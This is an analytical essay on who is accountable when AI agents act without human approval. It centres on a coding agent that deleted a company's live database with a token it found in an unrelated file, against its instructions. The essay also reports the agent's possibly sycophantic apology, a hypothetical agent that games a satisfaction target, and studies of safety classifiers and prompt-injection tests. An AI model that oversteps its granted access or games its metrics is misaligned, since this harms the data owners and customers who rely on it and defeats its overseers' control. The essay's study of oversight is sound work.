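On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

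The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate test environment, when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This required an API token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. One request deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

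The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them.

| Party | Its part in the deletion | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the owner | Ran the agent and kept the token in a file | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Supplied the agent and some of its safety rules | No reply in the news reports |
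| Anthropic, the model developer | Supplied the model | No reply in the news reports |
| Railway, the hosting firm | Accepted the request and deleted the volume at once | Blamed a "rogue customer AI", then changed its own system |

Critics said Crane had given the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article.

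Railway's position shifted after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports his later statement to ABC News, in which he stressed that the customer's AI had a token with full permissions and had used an old route into the system. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this route lacked the 48-hour delay that already applied when a person deleted something through Railway's website. Railway also offered narrower tokens, contrary to what Crane believed, but hadn't made it obvious which one to pick.

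Railway recovered the data within days. It had copies at another site, and the backups Crane thought he had lost had only disappeared from view. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

The data would have stayed safe if the agent had asked first, if the token had carried narrower permissions, or if the delay had applied everywhere. There are therefore at least three good answers to who caused the harm, but none of them settles who should pay. That probably depends more on the contracts between the companies, which often limit what a vendor owes, than on their public statements.

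A year earlier, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it had much less room to blame another vendor.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can be sycophantic. An angry question from the owner makes an apology more likely. The agent's explanation fits the facts, but the record of the request is much better evidence of what happened.

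Crane told Aquino that he had been watching from his computer as it happened, so he was on the loop, but nine seconds wasn't enough time for that to help.

### Tracing harm through a chain of sub-agents

PocketOS had one agent and one disastrous request, so its owner could soon see what had gone wrong. Suppose a lead agent had split the job instead. It asks one sub-agent to find a working login, and the sub-agent returns a token without saying which file it came from. The lead agent then gives the token to another sub-agent and tells it to clear the faulty test storage.

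The sub-agent that deleted the volume followed its instructions and used a token that its lead supplied. The lead relied on a report that looked fine, and the sub-agent that found the token deleted nothing. Each agent's log looks reasonable by itself because the important fact, that the token was for something else, was lost in the handoff between two agents.

An investigator reconstructing this needs to know which agent gave each instruction, what the receiving agent could read at the time, and whose permission the key represented. Outside services may not have that information. Railway's system treated the request like one from any other program with a valid token, and the request would have looked the same if the fifth agent in a chain had sent it.

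An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, warns that systems that start sub-agents can produce logs faster than any team can meaningfully review. The 50 agents in the earlier example, together taking 1,000 actions an hour, would produce about 4.4 million entries in six months of continuous work. Someone could find a known deletion among them by searching for the name of the volume, but a gradual change is much harder to find. The article describes a hypothetical agent meant to raise customer satisfaction that learns to avoid difficult conversations instead of solving problems. No single entry in its log is wrong. By the time anyone notices, the developer can say the design was reasonable, and the people monitoring the agent can say they were looking for something else.

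Responsibility inside a company can be just as unclear. James Cook of IBM gave Aquino the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, works out what the employee can claim, suggests a plan and files the request. If the advice is wrong, the fault could lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process. Giving each task to a separate sub-agent with its own owner would help only if errors stayed within the sub-agent that made them, but one sub-agent's wrong calculation may result from another's poor summary of the policy.

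A company can avoid much of this by naming one owner for the whole job before it starts. That owner answers for the result whichever part fails, so the employee doesn't have to wait for an investigation. The company still needs to trace the fault to fix it or to recover money from a vendor.

### What the law requires of a person

The main rules here are the EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its new Product Liability Directive, along with the framework for agentic AI that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026.

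| Rule | What it requires of people | What it doesn't require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people who can override or stop a high-risk system | Approval of each output, except in some biometric identification | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement in some serious decisions about individuals | Review of other work, such as most code | Applies now |
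| Product Liability Directive | No reviewer at all | Proof that anyone was careless | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Approval at important checkpoints | Approval of routine steps | Voluntary |

**The AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 14* covers how companies design high-risk systems. The people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't have to ensure that they overcome it. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. At least two people must confirm it, though police and border control may be exempt from this requirement.

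The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, though the chart may not show whether the people assigned to oversight can do the job.

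The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), although special rules apply to public authorities. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a database. These articles would probably not have covered PocketOS even if they had applied at the time, and they wouldn't cover the online shop's invoice code either.

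Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, so the human gets involved only after the decision and only on request.

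Courts have looked at how much people actually contribute to a decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a sub-agent that ranks loan applicants might be making the decision, even if a person signs the final letter.

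The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft of the member states' position dropped the change, which suggests they were reluctant too. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the present Article 22 applies until a new law replaces it.

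Under the new **Product Liability Directive**, a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It also covers the makers of components, so if a coding tool is defective because of the model inside it, both the tool maker and the model's developer could be liable. The victim can claim the whole amount from either, and the companies then divide the bill between themselves. This suits chains of agents from several vendors, because the victim doesn't have to work out each vendor's share.

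Victims still have to show a defect, a loss and a link between them. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if it wasn't for professional use.

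Singapore's framework comes closest to requiring a human in the loop for agents like the one at PocketOS. It recommends that organisations divide responsibility in advance among developers, vendors, deployers and users, and set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data. It also recommends that they regularly check whether this oversight works and add automated monitoring. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but organisations remain legally answerable for what their agents do.

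### Rules that projects and professions make for themselves

Open-source projects often demand more of a person than these laws do. The Linux kernel project allows code written with AI, but it forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. A person must review the code, add the line and take full responsibility. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read everything a model wrote before they ask anyone else to review it. It treats the contributor as the author and bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned AI-written contributions since 2024.

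The projects have a practical reason to be stricter. A bank can recover money from a vendor, but a volunteer project can't expect compensation from a stranger who submitted bad code. It can only refuse the code or the contributor. Without stricter rules, its few reviewers would also use up their time on changes that the people submitting them had never read.

In mathematics, the argument is about who may be listed as a paper's author. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

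The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. This objection is weaker for a machine-checked proof, but somebody still has to answer for whether the theorem means what the paper claims and whether the paper credits earlier work. A company can do that, so OpenAI's practice at least names a party that can issue a correction. Listing Claude as the author doesn't name such a party, though readers with complaints will presumably contact Anthropic.

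A developer can also write rules for its models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would have stopped at the failed login and told Crane.

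However, the PocketOS agent had instructions not to take destructive actions, and it took one anyway. Training a model on a code may work better than putting rules in a prompt, but Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training, and a revised version is not due to guide development until 2027. A model's willingness to be shut down helps only if somebody gives the order in time. If a model breaks the code, Microsoft or its customer will have to answer for it.

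### Does accountability need a reviewer?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

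Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

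Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's answer even though nobody at the airline had approved it. Accountability requires a party that must answer for the harm and can pay for it, so the need for accountability does not mean that a person must review each output.

The Air Canada case was small, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Under that rule, a company that reviews its agents' work has a better defence than one that doesn't. But testing the chatbot on a thousand questions before launch could also count as reasonable care, and for a cheap service it probably makes more sense than having a person read every answer.

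Liability does give a company a reason to pay for review where the stakes are high. Let p be the chance that an output is harmful, L the loss if it gets through, m the reviewer's miss rate and c the cost of one review. Ignoring false alarms, review is worth the money if

p(1 − m)L > c.

Suppose one chatbot answer in 1,000 costs the airline C$812, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Each review then saves about 41 cents on average. If a review takes two minutes and the reviewer earns C$30 an hour, it costs C$1, so the airline is better off paying the occasional claim. Now suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy data worth C$1 million, and the reviewer again catches half of the bad ones. Each review still costs C$1 but saves C$50 on average, so it is worth doing.

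A company doing this calculation will count only the losses it expects to bear. Few passengers would go to a tribunal over C$650, so the airline's expected loss is smaller than the harm to its customers. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large disaster, and money doesn't repair every kind of harm. In these cases, a legal duty to have someone approve the action can protect people better than liability afterwards. But this argument rests on prevention, so it holds only if the reviewer catches harmful actions.

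### Is it fair to blame someone who couldn't have known?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can't fairly hold people responsible for machines that learn. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they knew enough about what it would do and could control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict how it will behave after it has adapted to its surroundings, so nobody meets these conditions if it does harm. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

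Agents fit his description fairly well. Crane didn't know that the token could delete his database, and he had no reason to expect the agent to search unrelated files. Anthropic couldn't have predicted that particular request either.

Matthias's argument is much stronger about blame than about liability. The law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't have predicted in detail. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work, even if it chose and trained the employee well. The employer gains from the work, can insure against the risk, and decides how much the employee may do. The same is true of a company that runs agents. Nobody could have predicted the exact request at PocketOS, but it was widely known in the industry by 2026 that agents sometimes delete things.

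Liability may not change anyone's behaviour. Fining a party that could not have acted differently prevents no future harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. At PocketOS, that was arguably Railway, which needed only to apply a delay it already used elsewhere. Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but only if he had suspected a danger that Railway's design obscured.

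Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, even if the operator had little control, and that this protects the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The emergency began when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The pilots then made serious mistakes, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over a confusing aircraft without warning. The Mondaq article uses the same crash as an example of automation bias. It claims that the pilots had lost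 the habit of trusting their own judgement and that they had accurate information, even though the speed readings disagreed.

The safety driver in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 was in a position closer to that of someone who oversees agents. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, and had left her to watch alone for hours.

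An employee who has to approve 30 tool calls an hour risks becoming a moral crumple zone. If an approved command deletes customer records, the log will show the employee's name, but it may not show that they had two minutes to decide, couldn't see the sub-agents' instructions and had a manager who complained about delays. A Linux contributor is in a much better position, because they chose to submit the code and can spend a month reading it before they do.

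Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act partly guard against this by placing the duties on the companies that make and use the system, and by requiring that the people who oversee it have the authority and support to do so. Outside high-risk uses, a company can apply the same standard voluntarily by accepting liability for the whole system and disciplining a reviewer only if that person had the time and information to spot the fault and could have refused without a penalty.

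## What have organisations let agents do without approval, and how did it go?

Most organisations that let agents act without approval started with work that is easy to undo. Few have reported serious trouble, but most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves, and hardly any measured harm directly.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The calculation for Air Canada's chatbot also helps a company decide which approvals to drop first. With the loss L and the review cost c as before, e for the chance of an error and d for the share of errors caught, a review pays for itself if

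e·d·L > c.

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If an error would cost $5,000, the company can justify spending up to $30 on each review. If an error would cost $50, it can justify only $0.30, which pays for a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

As agents improve, their error rate e falls, and reviewing actions where mistakes are cheap stops being worthwhile long before reviewing those where mistakes are expensive. If a review costs $1, the company should stop reviewing the $50 actions once fewer than about 1 in 30 are wrong, but keep reviewing the $5,000 actions until fewer than 1 in 3,000 are wrong.

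Organisations keep human approval longest for irreversible actions because nothing limits the loss. Suppose an agent at the online shop wipes the table of customer records. This might cost the shop $500 if it has a backup from an hour ago, or $500,000 if it has none. If one command in 10,000 does this and the reviewer catches 60% of them, each review is worth 3 cents with the backup and $30 without it. The backup therefore reduces the need for approval more than a somewhat better agent would.

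### What users do as they gain experience

Many people who use coding agents choose to stop approving individual actions. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

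Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for those reasons may not be looking for danger. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

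Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved in those months, so more intervention might still have helped.

Long unsupervised runs were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had risen from 25 minutes in early autumn. Claude also limited its own autonomy to some extent by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

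Anthropic studied agents built by other companies by sampling 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which developers use to access its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of calls overall, but the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Under the decision rule, the share should probably rise with complexity, since complex work is more likely to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

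Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This is encouraging for a company that wants people to check only those actions. The 50 agents in the earlier example, which together take 1,000 actions an hour, would take about eight irreversible ones, and one person spending two minutes on each could check them in 16 minutes. But the software has to identify them first, and an agent that misunderstands what a command does may also misjudge whether it can be undone.

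These figures have serious limits. They cover one provider, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic's researchers checked some labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests.

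Newer data suggest that approval has become rarer, or at least more of a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users who do get prompts approve 97% of them, but they reject 39% of plans. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a vendor of software for engineering managers, reports that over 80% of long-running turns have little supervision. These sources define supervision differently, so their figures cannot be combined to show a trend.

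### Replacing the approval prompt with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. The software sends each tool call to a classifier instead of asking the user for approval. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

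Anthropic compared the classifier with people by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The table shows how the testers and auto mode handled the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
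|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than developers' own accounts of how they approve requests.

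The results also show that a tired reviewer prevents little loss. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy data worth $1 million, for an average expected loss of $100 per command. A tester who reads every prompt would save $13.60 per command, and the classifier would save $89. Adding the tester to the classifier would save only another 57 cents. The gain is small because the testers caught very little, not because their errors were correlated with the classifier's (the correlation between their misses is only about 0.09).

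They also had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own code and nothing they approved could hurt them. An engineer looking after a live database would probably do better. Anthropic published no false alarm rate, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an agent that does more work when nobody interrupts it.

It also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session, counting an action as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

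Users chose their own mode, though, and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more harm even if manual approval works well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often auto mode does harm overall.

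Tests exposed more weaknesses in the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate fell to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes an academic test in which an early version missed most of the unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

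At Anthropic, the classifier has stopped some expensive mistakes. In one long session, it blocked Claude's attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is consistent with the decision rule.

### Merging code that no person has read

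Some software teams have also dropped human review for some finished code. The web hosting company Vercel has a language model rate the risk of each pull request in its largest codebase, and those rated low-risk can go live without human review. Vercel reports the results in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

During the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and Vercel reverted (undid) none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review. At that rate, it would have reverted two or three of the 671, so the difference could easily be luck. Rollbacks, in which the company returns to an earlier version of its software, fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week.

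Only one rollback involved a change that had caused an incident. The model had rated that change as high-risk, and a human had reviewed and approved it.

Vercel doesn't leave every decision to the model. Vercel says any pull request that changes 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and changes to protected parts of the codebase always need human review. Engineers can also report wrong ratings, and the company adds confirmed mistakes to its tests of the model. These conditions matter because the experiment supports removing review only from changes that this system rates low-risk.

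Intercom, which makes customer service software, has taken a similar step. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* says that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and that over 19% of pull requests are approved automatically, with no human reviewer. Changes are small and reach customers about 12 minutes after the merge, so engineers can find and undo a bad one while they still remember it. In terms of the decision rule, Intercom keeps L low instead of trying to raise d.

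Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that Intercom reverted 0.53% of the code AI wrote for its backend and 5.39% of the code people wrote. These figures compare code by who wrote it, not by whether anyone reviewed it, so they are weak evidence for dropping review. People may also have kept the hardest changes for themselves. Rewind adds that all of Intercom's past outages followed changes that a human had approved. Approval therefore doesn't prevent every outage, but if people approved nearly all changes in those years, the outages are little evidence of whether working without approval is safer.

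Other teams have gone further and reported less about the results. At OpenAI, people may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing, according to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, reports that this team built an internal product of more than a million lines in five months, averaging 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. These figures measure only output, so a team that merged a lot of faulty code could have matched them. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a stricter system at the security company StrongDM, whose rules forbid humans to review code. Agents work on the code until it satisfies a set of specifications and test scenarios.

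A more gradual approach is to remove approval from one type of task at a time. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who used agents to clear a backlog. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that needed human judgement. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions to a person, and the leader gradually handed over more complex changes. Anthropic's engineers have sent agents to handle 500 bug fixes independently, but the company does not say how many fixes were wrong.

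### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has moved much more slowly than software companies in letting AI act without approval. Software companies can usually undo a bad change within minutes, but a patient who takes the wrong medicine for 90 days may not recover so easily. In January 2026, the state began a trial in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the AI as a "multi-agent AI system" and reduces human review in three phases.

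| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The system checks the patient's identity, compares the prescription with a national database, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients or pharmacists can ask for one at any time.

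Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that seven months after the trial began, it was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. According to the article, Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, which would be much weaker than the check the draft agreement requires.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

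The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the score. Nobody rechecked the 91% for renewals that the first physician should have questioned. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they knew the AI's decision before making their own, which could have influenced them. The state has since started an independent review.

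Even on the generous figure, 3% of the recommended renewals satisfied neither physician. If all of those were errors and each review costs $10, reviewing every renewal pays for itself when the average error would do more than $333 of harm. Many of the 3% may have needed only a routine test, but one missed drug interaction could do far more than $333 of harm.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the trial was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. This argument defends phase one well, but not phase three. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It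 noted that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

Utah approved three more trials in October and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In one trial, a Nolla Health app prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*). Physicians then check at least 10% each month. The review period is shorter than Doctronic's, which makes sense because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

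Nolla also has to meet accuracy requirements before each reduction in oversight. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a case in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

### How much does a clean record prove?

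A run of successes rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have happened by now. If an agent handles n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate q, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
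|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 671 | 0.45% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Vercel used a slightly more cautious formula for its 671 pull requests and got an upper limit of 0.6%. That is low enough for changes that engineers can undo in minutes. If Doctronic had treated 250 patients without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%, which few patients would accept from a doctor renewing their prescription.

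A clean record in phase one would reflect the work of both the AI and the physicians, because when a physician stops a dangerous renewal, the patient isn't harmed and the record stays clean. To predict what will happen without the physicians, Utah has to count how often they would have changed the decision, and that number isn't zero.

Nolla's rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients should, the system could catch all ten and still miss up to 26% of hard stops in the long run.

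The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but agents often face similar ones. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, attacked Claude models in auto mode with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that would put the success rate below 0.42%, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If a model that resists an attack once nearly always resists it again, the test is equivalent to little more than 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 4.2%. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

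Doctronic's system covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug if demand were even. But many of them will take common medicines for blood pressure or cholesterol, and some drugs will have no patients. A fault affecting one rare drug could therefore go undetected in all 1,250 reviewed cases. Copies of an agent also share their faults, so a single fault can reach everyone it applies to before anyone notices, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

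A track record also applies only to the model version that produced it. If Doctronic took seven months to see 250 patients and continued at that pace, it would need 70 years to see 30,000, and it would replace its model many times before then. The health policy researcher Michelle Mello warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that a vendor may significantly change a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. After each update, a company could rerun old cases through the new version and have a person review every decision that changed. That would preserve some of the evidence, but it wouldn't show how the new version handles situations that weren't in the old cases.

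Coding agents produce evidence much faster. At 1,000 actions an hour, the fleet of 50 agents would reach 30,000 actions in just over a day. But most of those would be harmless edits, and far fewer could have deleted a database, as an agent did at PocketOS.

### Harm that nobody reports

About three months into the Doctronic trial, Utah said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also says that physicians' disagreements with the system posed minor-to-moderate risk at most, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reports makes an obvious disaster unlikely, but other harm could have gone unreported.

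A harm is reported only if someone notices it, connects it to the renewal and tells the company or the state. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may do none of these. The draft agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware".

Underreporting also makes the 3/n limit too low. If people report only a share s of harmful cases, the upper limit on the harm rate after n cases with no reports is about 3/(ns). With no reports among 250 patients, the rate could be as high as 6% if only one in five harms is reported, instead of 1.2% if all are.

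The software teams have the same problem, since they mostly count the faults that somebody found.

| Deployment | What the organisation counted | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous commands blocked, and harm in flagged sessions | Harm in sessions that its safety systems didn't flag |
| Vercel's low-risk changes | Reverts and rollbacks | Faults that nobody has noticed, and faults fixed without a revert |
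| Intercom's AI-written code | Reverts | The same faults, and any effect of skipping review |
| OpenAI's internal product | Lines of code and pull requests | Every kind of fault |
| Doctronic's renewals | Agreement with physicians, and reported incidents | Harm that nobody connects to the renewal |

Vercel or Intercom would count code that leaks the online shop's invoices as a success until a customer complained. To measure such faults, a company can take a random sample of changes that skipped review, mix in changes that a person had approved, and have experts examine them all closely without knowing which are which. If the experts find serious faults as often in the reviewed changes as in the others, the review was adding little.

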